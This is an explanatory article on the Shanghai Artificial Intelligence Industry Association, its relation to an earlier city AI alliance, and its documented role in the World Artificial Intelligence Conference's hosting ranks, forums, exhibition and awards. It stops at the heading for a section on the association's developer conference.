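# The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

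## The conference and the association

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly event in Shanghai, part policy meeting and part trade fair, which Chinese ministries and the city government have hosted since 2018. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association is a trade body for the city's AI companies. It made its public debut on 11 July 2020, at the closing ceremony of the third conference, so it could not have helped to start WAIC, though accounts of the conference often call it a co-organizer.

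WAIC usually takes place in July and combines speeches by officials with a large exhibition. At the main forum on 17 July 2026, Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, promised coordinated work on algorithms, computing and data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). In the exhibition halls, Huawei publicly showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a computing system with 1,024 AI cards, for the first time. *중 상하이 WAIC, 1천100여 개 기업 집결...AI가 바꾸는 산업의 미래* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, puts the number of exhibiting companies, including Huawei, at more than 1,100. Xinhua counts the 2026 conference as the ninth, so WAIC has not skipped a year, even in 2020, when the pandemic pushed most of the programme online. Diplomacy has recently taken up more of the event. A High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance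 has been part of it since 2024, and on the eve of the 2026 conference 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### The alliance of 2019

Before the association existed, Shanghai had another AI industry body that already had a role in WAIC. A city policy document on AI development had called for an industry alliance, and INESA, a state-owned electronics and information technology group, took the lead in forming one. *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟*, a notice from Shanghai SASAC, the city agency that supervises state-owned companies, lists the 22 founding units. They included state-owned groups such as the carmaker SAIC and Shanghai Electric, the local arms of China's three big telecom operators, and technology companies such as Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. The list also included two foreign names, Microsoft's research laboratory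 in Shanghai and the Swiss engineering company ABB.

The launch ceremony took place on 25 April 2019, according to *Shanghai focuses on building an AI innovation ecosystem* (2019), published by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. The Commission is responsible for the city's AI industry policy, and the founding companies acted under its guidance.

A month later, on 24 May, the alliance held its first chairmen's meeting. Wu Jianxiong, chairman of both INESA and the alliance, attended with representatives of more than 20 sponsors and two senior Commission officials. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's official summary, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance held the first chairmen meeting* (2019), records that Wu and the sponsors exchanged views on several subjects, including "supporting the running of" WAIC. Zhang Ying,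 the Commission's chief engineer, wanted the alliance to organize major projects and form an "organic interaction" with the conference. She also asked it to study policy, standards and ethics and bring suggestions to the city. The Commission clearly expected the alliance to be useful to WAIC, but the summary records no specific duty or official title for it at the conference.

The alliance formally launched on 2 July 2019, when its council met for the first time. By then, 55 organizations sat on the council and more than a hundred had joined as members, according to Shanghai SASAC's report on the unveiling, *上海人工智能发展联盟揭牌成立*. Wu set the alliance five tasks, the first of which included using WAIC as a place for members to meet and do business with one another. He also wanted the alliance to help run an AI innovation competition, draft industry standards, and study the legal and ethical problems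 of AI.

At WAIC 2019, the alliance hosted the "AI Gala" on 30 August for more than 200 officials, executives and academics, with INESA as the organizer. The alliance gave certificates to the winners of the conference's top award. According to Shanghai SASAC's account of the evening, *AI Gala点亮黄浦江畔，全球人工智能精英汇聚上海滩！*, it also announced three specialized committees, for finance, medicine and education.

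### From alliance to association

The association describes its origin in a short profile in *Sponsors*, the sponsor list of IJCAI, a large international AI research conference. Ten companies, including INESA, initiated the association at the beginning of 2020, and it was formally founded that July at the WAIC closing ceremony, with city government leaders present. In 2021 the association was IJCAI's only top-tier sponsor, ranking above Baidu and Huawei.

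*Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020), a press report from the day, lists the association as one of three new "ecosystem platforms", alongside the Baiyulan Open AI Lab and the Zhangjiang AI Empowerment Center. SHINE's *Billion dollars result from AI conference* (2020), from the same day, also reports that a group of AI platforms debuted at the closing ceremony. The association was a minor item on the programme. The headlines focused on the new Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled in person, and on the signing of investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan (about 4.3 billion US dollars).

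Whether the association is the alliance under a new name is harder to say. A good deal points that way:

- INESA was the main initiator of the alliance and one of the ten companies behind the association.
- The Commission guided both.
- Both have used the English abbreviation SAIA.
- The alliance took "empowerment, innovation, cooperation" as its three themes, and the association gives the same three words as its development concept.
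- The association has committees for finance and medicine and has been preparing one for education, the three fields that the alliance chose in August 2019.

Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek, SenseTime and Shanghai Electric were also founders of the alliance and later members of the association. This overlap is limited evidence of a link between the two, since large companies join many such bodies. First Pacific Technology Group, for example, helped found the alliance and the unrelated Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association within a few months of each other.

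However, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the Shanghai Municipal Government's foreign investment guide, lists the association and the "Shanghai AI Development Alliance" as separate industry bodies. The guide reports results for 2025, more than five years after the association's launch. If the association had absorbed the alliance in 2020, the city would have had little reason to go on listing both. An investment brochure is not a legal register, though, and an old name can remain in one for years after the body has stopped work. But the association's own account also counts against a simple change of name, because it begins in 2020 with ten companies and does not mention the alliance or its 22 founders.

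The alliance may never have been a legal entity. The 2019 notices describe its ceremonies, council and members but do not mention registration, the step that gives a Chinese non-profit its legal personality. If the alliance never registered, the association could take over its work, committees and contacts, but not its legal identity. The public record contains no notice of a merger, a dissolution or a transfer of staff, so legal succession is unproven, and the city's list makes it unlikely. The evidence shows at most that the association continued much of the alliance's work, with INESA and the Commission still behind it.

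### A trade body under city guidance

In a longer profile on Fudan University's *Partners* page, the association describes itself as a non-profit that AI companies and related organizations in Shanghai formed voluntarily. In the IJCAI profile it uses the term "social organization", the Chinese legal category for non-profit membership bodies that register with a civil affairs department. It is therefore not a government office, but it is less independent of government than a reader might expect of a trade association elsewhere, because it works under the guidance of the Commission, which makes policy for its members' industry.

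Besides serving its members, the association lists among its tasks researching the industry, analysing its performance, attracting investment to the city and handling international exchanges. A city economic department would otherwise have to do much of this itself. One product of this arrangement is *AI Pioneer Excellent AI Application Cases for SMEs in Shanghai*, a casebook on how small and medium-sized firms use AI. The association compiled it with two Shanghai offices that promote small business, and the Commission is named on the cover as the guiding body. The association also calls itself the secretariat of WAIC, but this claim needs checking against the conference's official credits.

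The association's members fall into three groups. The first includes big technology companies, such as Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and AI specialists such as SenseTime and iFlytek. The second consists of younger firms in fields like chips, autonomous driving and robots. The third consists of organizations that buy or use AI. The association calls them "scene units" because they supply the settings where the technology is used, and gives Bank of China, Shanghai Electric and the public hospital group Shenkang as examples. Because its members include both buyers and sellers of AI, the association is well placed to recruit exhibitors and audiences for a trade fair.

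The association has four specialized committees, which cover the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), financial AI, medical AI and intelligent robots. It has two working committees, one for standards and one for talent. It has also been preparing groups for intelligent transport, smart terminals (phones, glasses and similar devices) and education.

The association's influence reaches furthest beyond its own members through standards. Chinese provinces and province-level cities such as Shanghai can issue local standards for their own territory, which technical committees of experts draft and review. The association says it built China's first local system of AI standards, and that it set up and runs the city's technical committee for AI. It also says it took part in drafting national standards and helped bring into force the country's first provincial-level AI regulation. These are the association's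 own claims, and trade bodies use the word "first" freely. However, a speaker biography from the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration, *Speaker of Round-Table I* (2025), supports the link to the technical committee. It lists Zhong Junhao as secretary-general of both the association and the Shanghai AI Standardization Technical Committee, so the same person holds the senior administrative post in the companies' trade body and in the committee that works on standards for those companies.

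Zhong is the association's most visible figure. He also chairs a research institute for the metaverse and intelligent technology, and he was still secretary-general in March 2026, when he spoke to the newspaper *Securities Times* at a developer conference in Shanghai. He said there that fear of the risks should not stop the development of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and that safety controls should advance alongside it, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association* (2026). Three days before the 2026 WAIC opened, his deputy, Xu Qi, briefed Chinese and foreign media on the exhibition at an event held by the city government's information office, according to 刘's *世界人工智能大会即将开启 上海“先导产业”加速寻找确定性* (2026).

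A secretary-general runs the daily business of a Chinese association, while the chair is normally a separate post, often held by the head of a member company. It is unclear who chairs the association now. It names no chair in either profile, and only Zhong and Xu appear in the official and press notices of 2025 and 2026. Wu Jianxiong chaired the alliance in 2019, but that was a different body. The association gives no member total, but says it includes most of the leading AI companies in Shanghai.

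### The technology association

The figure of 317 members that circulates for a Shanghai AI association belongs to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association, a separate body with a similar name. The technology association began in July 2019, a year before the industry association's launch and in the same month as the alliance's first council meeting. It answers to a different part of the city government, the Science and Technology Commission, and is registered with the city's Civil Affairs Bureau. These details come from the Minhang District Government's online profile, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association* (2023).

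| | The alliance | The industry association | The technology association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Launch on 25 April 2019; first council meeting on 2 July 2019 | Initiated in early 2020; launch on 11 July 2020 | July 2019 |
| City department | Commission of Economy and Informatization | Commission of Economy and Informatization | Science and Technology Commission |
| Founders | 22 units, led by INESA | 10 companies, including INESA | 13 units, including First Pacific Technology Group |
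| Members | More than 100 (July 2019) | No published total | 317 (end of 2022) |
| English abbreviation | SAIA in 2019; SAA in the city's recent guide | SAIA | SAITA |

Both associations deal with standards, investment and medical AI, and both present themselves as a bridge between companies and the city. According to Minhang District Government, 72% of the technology association's member enterprises produce AI goods, 16% develop software or provide services, and 12% do research and development. In the 2021 IJCAI profile, the industry association calls itself "the only social organization" that represents Shanghai's AI industry, which is doubtful because the technology association had already been working there for two years.

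## Who hosts, who organizes and who assists

Large events in China usually credit the bodies behind them by rank, and four ranks matter for WAIC. The event takes place in the name and on the authority of the host (*zhuban*). The organizer (*chengban*) carries it out, and the co-organizer (*xieban*) assists the organizer. A supporting unit (*zhichi danwei*) backs the event but has no stated responsibility for it. "Co-organizer" suggests a higher rank than *xieban* does, because English readers are likely to imagine an equal partner.

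### What each rank implies

Local governments and learned societies write their own definitions of these terms. Xuchang, a city in Henan province, defines "host" and "organizer" in its rules for trade exhibitions, *许昌市促进会展业发展暂行办法*. The host draws up the plan, coordinates the work and bears the main responsibility. The organizer signs a contract with the host and handles specific jobs such as recruiting exhibitors, publicity, security and transport. The rules don't apply in Shanghai, but they illustrate the usual relationship, in which an organizer may do nearly all the work but gets its authority from the host.

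The China Computer Federation, a society for computer scientists, covers ownership in more detail in its rules for academic events, *中国计算机学会学术活动组织条例* (2018). When the federation hosts an event, it owns the name, the economic rights and the intellectual property, and it takes on the legal, political and economic responsibility. Joint hosts agree among themselves how to divide these rights and responsibilities. When the federation only co-organizes or supports another body's event, it owns nothing and bears none of that responsibility, and any rights it has depend on its agreement with the other bodies. Under these rules, a co-organizer has no more legal standing than a supporter, although it ranks higher in the credits.

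The China Association for Science and Technology, itself a WAIC host, told its member societies in *关于进一步加强学术会议规范管理的五条措施* (2022) that the first-named host of a joint academic meeting bears the main responsibility for managing it. That rule is for learned societies, so applying it to WAIC would be risky. The foreign ministry is now listed first among WAIC's hosts, but this may reflect protocol, since the ministry also comes first in the State Council's customary order of ministries.

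The ranks are less informative about money. The Shanghai government was the host of a technology trade fair in June 2026 and put the exhibition work out to tender for up to 4.6466 million yuan. The tender document, *第十二届中国（上海）国际技术进出口交易会*, required the contractor to bring in at least 900 exhibitors. The contractor would receive half its fee once the stands were up and the rest after it had cleared the halls and passed a final check. The China International Import Expo, also in Shanghai, had a more permanent arrangement in 2020. It listed the Ministry of Commerce and the city government as hosts, and its own bureau and the exhibition centre's company as organizers. It listed the World Trade Organization and several UN agencies separately as "cooperating units". In both cases, government hosted the event and left much of the practical work to a specialized body.

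### The hosts of WAIC

WAIC's hosts are all state bodies or national institutions close to the state. The first conference, in September 2018, had seven hosts and the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018). By 2025 the number had grown to ten.

| Host | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | | | | Yes | Yes |
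| National Development and Reform Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Education | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission | | | | | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
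| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| China Association for Science and Technology | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai Municipal Government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2021 list comes from China Daily's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021), and the 2023 list comes from Shanghai Maritime University's *关于2023世界人工智能大会情况介绍* (2023), an introduction for universities. Both lists contain the same eight bodies. For the later years, the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality issued two official statements, both titled *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024; 2025).

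The largest change came in 2024, when the ministries of foreign affairs and education joined and the Chinese Academy of Engineering dropped out. The foreign ministry probably joined because the High-Level Meeting became part of the conference, and of its official title, that year. The education ministry may have joined because education and talent were among the forum themes. The city gave no reason for the engineering academy's departure, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences stayed.

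In 2025 the national agency that supervises companies owned by the central government became the conference's tenth host. (A separate Shanghai agency supervises city-owned companies.) More than 30 of the central government's companies were due to exhibit that year.

Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, answered questions at the city's briefings in 2024 and 2025, and again on 7 July 2026. At the 2026 briefing, he said China had used WAIC as the basis for a platform for international exchange and cooperation, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

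The association is not on any of the five lists. Its absence alone does not establish its rank, because the lists include only hosts, not organizers or co-organizers.

English descriptions add to the confusion because "co-organizer" may refer to the highest rank in the credits or to one of the lowest. In Chinese, Huanqiu (2025) names the ten bodies and then uses the phrase for "jointly hosted". But UNIDO ITPO Shanghai, a UN industrial development office in the city, writes that WAIC 2021 "was co-organized by" the ministries, the academies and the city government, which were its hosts.

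### The organizing committee, the Commission and the districts

WAIC has ten hosts, but the city of Shanghai does most of the preparation. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) describes WAIC as Shanghai's "branded event", and the city said that year that its senior officials were personally overseeing the planning.

An organizing committee directs the conference, and its office handles the preparations. In 2020 the office's director was Chen Mingbo, who also coordinated work across departments as a deputy secretary-general of the city government. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The summary meeting of 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) Cloud Summit* (2020) shows the office at work. On 7 December 2020, seven months before the 2021 conference opened, about 120 people met to review the 2020 conference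 and begin preparing the next. The organizers presented plans for the dates, the halls and the online programme. They had also begun to collect themes, plan forums, negotiate with partners and recruit exhibitors.

Zhang Ying, then a vice-chair of the Commission, reviewed the 2020 conference on behalf of the committee's office. The Commission was evidently doing part of the office's work, and this was one of its regular duties. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018) lists organizing and coordinating international exchanges "such as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference" among the tasks of the Commission's AI division. The Commission posted this description in May 2018, almost four months before the first conference.

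It also supplied staff. Five days before the 2018 opening, Lu Xiaochun, the city's Party secretary for economy and informatization, chaired a meeting to mobilize the event's service staff. He told them to make sure they completed all their tasks, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Two commissions held a mobilization meeting of service assurance* (2018). Neither the association nor the alliance existed at that point.

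The same officials have stayed involved in WAIC as they moved between posts. Zhang was the Commission's chief engineer in 2019, its vice-chair in 2020 and its director by 2024. In 2025 she presented the conference plans as both director and deputy secretary-general of the city government. Wu Jincheng chaired the Commission in 2020 and attended the 2024 briefing as deputy secretary-general and head of Pudong New Area, one of the two districts most involved. Yicai's *Over 300 AI Products to Make Their Global Debut at WAIC* (2026) reports that a new director, Tang Wenkan, presented the 2026 programme. It is not clear who has directed the committee's office since Chen, but the Commission has kept its central role through several changes of personnel.

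The districts of Pudong and Xuhui provide the venues. District leaders attended the 2020 planning meeting and the briefings of 2024 and 2025. A district's part of the event can be large. The 2023 plan for the branch venue at Zhangjiang, a high-tech area in Pudong, included 23 forums, an exhibition of metaverse applications, several competitions and a three-day job fair. Shanghai Maritime University's introduction uses *chengban*, the verb for an organizer's role, for the Zhangjiang forums, so the ranks apply to parts of WAIC as well as to the whole.

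### Donghao Lansheng

Donghao Lansheng, a state-owned Shanghai group, runs WAIC's exhibition, ticketing and partner sales through its companies. Its chairman, Cao Wei, attended the December 2020 meeting, where the city promised to "deepen the market-oriented organization" of the conference. The group's president answered reporters' questions alongside representatives of the ministries, the Commission and the districts in 2024, and a vice-president did so in 2025.

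A purchasing document from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics shows what authority the group has. In June 2026 the university wanted to buy forum cooperation and publicity services at WAIC, with a budget of 405,000 yuan. The services included support for the conference's digital platform, data management, content for the official website and media, and live broadcasts of forums in the WAIC app, with replays available for a year. Chinese public bodies may buy from a single supplier without competition only on certain grounds, and the university asked an expert to assess whether this purchase qualified.

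*单一来源采购专家论证意见表* (2026) concluded that it did, on the legal ground that only one supplier could do the job. The proposed supplier was Shanghai Donghao Lansheng Weike Yinli Information Technology, one of the group's companies. Citing the conference's authorization documents, the reviewer described it as the "authorized executing body" for WAIC's organizer work. The reviewer said other suppliers could not independently and lawfully provide the full service, because it was tied to the official brand, the conference systems and the management of the site.

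This is strong evidence that the company has real authority to carry out the work. The reviewer had a reason to check the authorization, because the case for buying without competition depended on it. But the opinion does not reproduce the authorization or name the body that issued it, and it concerns one company's services rather than the whole conference. It also shows that a university planned to pay the company for a place in the official programme, whereas at the technology fair the host paid a contractor to run an exhibition.

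### The association as "secretariat"

The association's claim to a central role rests mainly on its profile at Fudan University. "As the Secretariat" of WAIC, it says, it "actively participates in the overall planning, integration, organization and coordination" of the conference. It also says it concentrates on certain parts, including the closing ceremony and the awards.

Some Chinese conferences treat the secretariat as a formal rank. In 2018, the World Robot Conference in Beijing listed one in its official credits, below the hosts and organizers. The secretariat was the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a learned society that was also one of the three organizers. A membership body can therefore be the official secretariat of a major state-backed conference, which makes the association's claim plausible. However, no comparable WAIC credit for the association has been found.

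According to the city's own account, the committee's office has the leading administrative role, under a senior official. The association was five months old when the office met its partners in December 2020. The Commission's summary of the meeting names eleven of the people present and does not mention the association, though it may have been represented among the other hundred or so. The text of the official World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021) report, which the committee's office signed, does not mention the association either. This is weak evidence about the association's role, because the text also omits Donghao Lansheng.

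The evidence suggests that the association, as a secretariat, does administrative work for the conference rather than making decisions about it. The association says that it "participates in" planning, which implies that somebody else leads the planning. The committee's office answers to the city government, and the companies that sell official services do so under a separate authorization. That leaves the secretariat to prepare sessions, contact speakers and companies, and coordinate the programme. The Commission would find it convenient to give this work to a trade body that it already guides and whose members it wants at the conference. This is an inference, and a written appointment from the committee could show that the association has wider powers.

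The association has one clear official credit, as a supporting unit of a smaller event. In 2026 WAIC added an academic conference, World Artificial Intelligence Conference Academic, hosted by its own committee, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Computer Federation. The association is one of its five supporting units. Under the federation's definitions, a supporting unit neither owns the event nor is responsible for it. But the credit does not prove that the association did little, because Donghao Lansheng is also a supporting unit, and a Donghao Lansheng company is authorized to do organizer work for WAIC as a whole.

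### Was it a co-organizer from 2018?

The date is wrong because the first two conferences took place before the association existed. It would still be wrong if the alliance's work were credited to the association, because the alliance also came after the first conference. Writers likely attached the conference's starting date to a body that joined later.

No official list found so far names the association as an organizer or co-organizer of WAIC in the years since 2020. Such a list may exist, because the city's press releases name only the hosts, and a full conference handbook would normally include lower-ranking roles as well. The highest role that the official credits support so far is "supporting unit of the 2026 academic conference".

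Credits for individual forums could also have contributed to the label. For a side meeting on AI governance on 18 July 2026, I-AIIG, Tsinghua University's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026) lists the WAIC committee's office as the "guiding organization", three institutes as organizers, Huawei as co-organizer and six supporters. The association is not listed. Huawei's credit was for that meeting, not for WAIC as a whole, and the same would be true of the association if it co-organized another forum. Similarly, hosting the AI Gala in 2019 did not make the alliance a host of the conference.

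The association has a better case for saying that it helps to organize WAIC if "organize" is meant in the everyday sense. It says that it helps to plan the conference and works on several of its segments, and its deputy secretary-general briefed the press for the city in 2026.

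## Forums, exhibition and awards

WAIC's programme consists mainly of forums, an exhibition, and awards and competitions. It also includes a part where visitors can try AI products, and the 2026 conference added sections for start-ups and recruitment. Donghao Lansheng runs the exhibition and the top award, while many bodies host the forums. The association has a small documented role in WAIC. The association's largest event, a developer conference, takes place months earlier.

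### How a forum gets onto the programme

The city describes the forum programme with a formula. In 2023 it was "1+1+2+10+N", which according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality meant an opening ceremony, a closing ceremony, two plenary sessions, ten themed forums and an open number of "ecosystem" forums. In the 2024 formula, "1+3+10+X", the 1 was the opening ceremony, which included a plenary session. The 3 stood for the main forums, whose subjects were science, industry and the global governance of AI, the 10 for themed forums, and the X for a variety of industry forums. Most of the events are in the last category, marked N or X. In 2021 there were 11 themed forums and nearly 100 others, according to the conference's report for that year.

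Outside organizations fill many of these places. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, Donghao Lansheng issued a public call for forum hosts, speakers, exhibits and other activities at the official kick-off meeting on 28 February 2023, a little over four months before that year's opening. It also announced the first group of cooperating organizations, and the Shanghai Law Society, the Hong Kong Trade Development Council and Tencent spoke for that group. It is not clear how Donghao Lansheng chose among applicants or what it charged them.

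The organizing committee, or its office, is usually the "guiding" body for a forum on the programme. This gives the forum official standing, but other organizations put it on. Each forum also has a host and often an organizer, co-organizers and supporters, all ranked below the committee.

The standards forum of 26 July 2025 had most of these layers. Zheng (2025), in *Intl experts convene to align AI standards during WAIC 2025*, gives the credits as follows:

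- The WAIC organizing committee guided the forum.
- The host was a centre belonging to the Global Alliance on Artificial Intelligence for Industry and Manufacturing, a network under the UN's industrial development agency.
- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and the China Electronics Standardization Institute supported it.
- The Shanghai branch of Bank of China was the co-organizer.

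More than 200 delegates attended, and the speakers included the president of the International Organization for Standardization. The forum launched initiatives on AI ethics, assessment and industrial use, and presented ten examples of AI serving sustainable development. Reports of the forum disagree about the two institutes' rank. SESEC (2025), a European standards office in China, calls them co-organizers rather than supporters.

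The forum returned on 17 July 2026, with the electronics standards institute as host and the research institute as organizer, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026). Its results included a new version of a benchmark for testing AI systems and standards for connecting AI agents. The association is not credited in either year, although it says it runs the city's technical committee for AI standards.

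Companies can also use a forum to present their own products. SenseTime organized a forum on large AI models on 27 July 2025. The AI committee of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce hosted it, under the guidance of the WAIC committee. SenseTime's *Forging the Future with Large Models* (2025) lists the launch of the company's robot software in the programme. SenseTime and Bank of China are both members of the association, but each received a forum credit that summer without partnering with it.

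Other forums had simpler arrangements. In 2021 the committee's office hosted a meeting of academic association presidents, which Tongji University organized (Huang, *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents*, 2021). In 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, hosted the forum on humanoid robots (Shine, *Humanoid robots in the spotlight at technology conference*, 2024).

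### The association's own forums

The association does not appear as host or co-host of a WAIC forum in any available credit list. It was the only supporting unit, a lower role, at one WAIC forum, on finance, blockchain and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains), held on 7 July 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *未来互联网 赋能新金融” 2022世界人工智能大会区块链+WEB3新发展论坛精彩抢先看* (2023). The Shanghai Financial Data Port, the Shanghai Financial Information Industry Association and a Tsinghua University institute for private equity hosted the forum. The agenda included a list of notable blockchain applications in finance and the launch of an investment alliance and a start-up incubator.

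The financial information association is also a trade body under the Commission's guidance, so that status did not prevent the AI association from hosting a forum. The AI association has a financial AI committee that would have suited this forum.

There is little evidence that the association held forums in its other fields, such as the metaverse, medical AI and robots. The 2023 programme for Zhangjiang included a full-day metaverse forum, several on medicine and one for developers, but Shanghai Maritime University gives only the timetable, not the individual hosts. A developer forum at WAIC 2022 took place in Lin-gang, a development zone in the south-east of the city. Lin-gang Special Area (2022) names local state-owned developers and the Linux Foundation among the participants, but not the association.

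WAIC holds about a hundred forums a year and few of their credit lists are published, so the association may well have hosted some. However, its profile at Fudan University does not include forums among the parts of WAIC it focuses on.

### The exhibition

The exhibition has grown at every conference for which both figures are available.

| Year | Area (square metres) | Exhibitors |
|---|---|---|
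| 2018 | 5,000 | 142 |
| 2019 | 17,000 | 303 |
| 2021 | 40,000 | 324 |
| 2022 | No figure found | More than 250 companies |
| 2023 | 50,000 | More than 400 |
| 2024 | More than 52,000 | More than 500 |
| 2025 | More than 70,000 | More than 800 |
| 2026 | More than 100,000 | More than 1,100 |

The first three rows come from the official report on 2021, and the 2022 figure comes from the Commission's review of that year. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality gave the 2023 and 2024 figures shortly before each conference opened. The 2025 figures are from Zhang and Ren (2025), in *[In Photos] Shanghai's WAIC Hosts China's Biggest Android Gathering*, and the 2026 figures are from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026). The areas may not be strictly comparable, because the 2023 figure covers only the main exhibition and the 2026 conference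 used three parts of the city.

Between 2021 and 2026 the exhibition area grew two and a half times, while the number of exhibitors more than tripled. Small firms may explain part of the difference. The 2026 exhibition was the first to have a section for one-person companies, with 180 places, according to Fudan University's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2026 to be Held in Shanghai* (2026).

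Donghao Lansheng runs the exhibition, and no source describes the association as sharing that role. The association could still help by bringing companies and buyers. In 2021 the conference held eight meetings to match exhibitors with about 200 buyers, and received 92 group visits, 29 of them from trade associations and industry alliances. The official report names some of these groups, but not the association. Shanghai companies, the companies it would most naturally represent, are also a minority of exhibitors. They made up 136 of the 324 exhibitors in 2021, and less than half in 2024 and 2025.

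### The youth paper award

The alliance's role in the awards is clearer than the association's. On 23 April 2020 the Shanghai Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for the city's scientists, invited entries for the new WAIC Youth Outstanding Paper Award. The WAIC organizing committee hosted the award, and the science association and the alliance organized it. The Commission was a supporting unit.

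Papers had to have appeared in a journal or at a conference since the start of 2017, and the first author could be no older than 40 at publication. Universities, companies and senior experts could recommend a paper, or the first author could enter it directly. The judging had three stages:

1. The review office checked that each entry met the formal requirements.
2. An executive committee reduced the entries to at most 20.
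3. A committee of AI experts voted by secret ballot for up to ten winners and up to ten nominees.

The science association hosted the review office, supplied the contacts and received the documents, so it seems to have done most of the administration, even though the alliance held the same rank. The notice does not give the alliance any separate task.

Entries closed on 5 June 2020, five weeks before the industry association launched. By 2023 the science association was organizing the award with two new partners, a Shanghai science foundation and an academic alliance of universities. Neither the AI industry alliance nor the industry association appears in the science association's 2023 notice. The industry association had evidently not taken over the alliance's role by then, though it could have been involved in 2021 or 2022. The award received 132 papers in 2021, 235 in 2023 and 159 in 2024.

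### The SAIL Award and the competitions

WAIC's highest honour, the Super AI Leader (SAIL) Award, recognizes AI projects rather than papers. The conference has given it every year since 2018, according to Shanghai Daily's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference's SAIL Award open for nomination* (2023). The conference's brochure for the 2025 award lists the organizing committee as host and Shanghai DLG Exhibitions & Event (Group), part of Donghao Lansheng, as organizer.

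Applications for 2025 were open from 1 February to 10 April, and projects had to be public by the end of March. Each company or institution could enter only one project, and could not enter the same one two years in a row. After a document check, two rounds of evaluation produced a "Top 30", and a final round in June and early July selected the winners. In 2024 there were five winners and ten runners-up, called "SAIL Stars". The winners included a computing system from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a power-grid simulator from China Southern Power Grid.

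The prize fund was 2 million yuan when the conference introduced it in 2023. The Commission's chairman announced the Top 30 in 2022, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The 30-day Countdown Press Conference of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2022* (2022). The 2025 brochure does not credit the association. The association might still help to find candidates or judges, but its members also compete for the award. Huawei's cloud business, for example, won in 2023.

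The alliance had more control over the Artificial Intelligence World Innovations (AIWIN) competition. In August 2019 it presented AIWIN as one of its five "brand products", according to Shanghai SASAC. In 2020 it organized the competition, which a private company operated, with a city research centre. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2020 Artificial Intelligence World Innovations(AIWIN) was officially launched on the whole network* (2020) describes contests based on industrial uses of AI and on technical problems.

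AIWIN was still one of WAIC's four main competitions in 2023, but it was not among the three listed in the city's 2024 announcement. No source shows that the association took over the competition.

The association runs its own competitions. In late 2025 it held a series of AI education contests with industry partners, under the guidance of the Commission and the city's education commission. The Mould Shanghai Cup organising committee's *关于上海市2025“模塑申城杯·人工智能+教育竞赛”第二批赛事的报名通知* (2025) treats these as city contests, separate from WAIC.

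The organizers of a 2026 contest in the same series reported its results at WAIC on 20 July. School pupils used AI to write software, and 12 teams presented their work to judges on 3 July at East China Normal University (ECNU). The two first prizes went to a map of ancient poetry and a running aid for blind people. The association was one of three hosts, and its deputy secretary-general, Xu Qi, was a judge. An investors' network of Stanford alumni, credited only as a co-organizer, conceived the contest and designed its format, according to ECNU's *Conclusion of the Inaugural Mould Shanghai Cup "AI-Native · Code Evolution"* (2026).

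### Closing ceremony, international work and talent

Besides competitions and awards, the association's Fudan profile lists three other parts of WAIC as its focus: the closing ceremony, international work and talent.

No available programme or credit list shows who produces the closing ceremony. The 2023 formula listed it separately, but the city's description of the 2024 programme mentions only an opening. A closing ceremony may still have been held in 2024, but it had become a less prominent part of the programme.

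The association may have helped bring international partners to WAIC. It sponsored the research conference IJCAI in 2021, and WAIC announced its first collaboration with IJCAI in 2023, but nobody credits the association with the agreement. WAIC gave at least one international job to a private company, appointing Transphere Consulting in 2026 to recruit overseas candidates for the SAIL Award, according to PR Newswire's *Global AI Innovators Welcomed as WAIC Opens Applications for 2026 SAIL Award* (2026).

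WAIC has offered job fairs and, in 2026, a recruitment section. A Donghao Lansheng company introduced that year's programme for young entrepreneurs. The association may help prepare any of these activities, but public records do not show which ones.

### The developer conference

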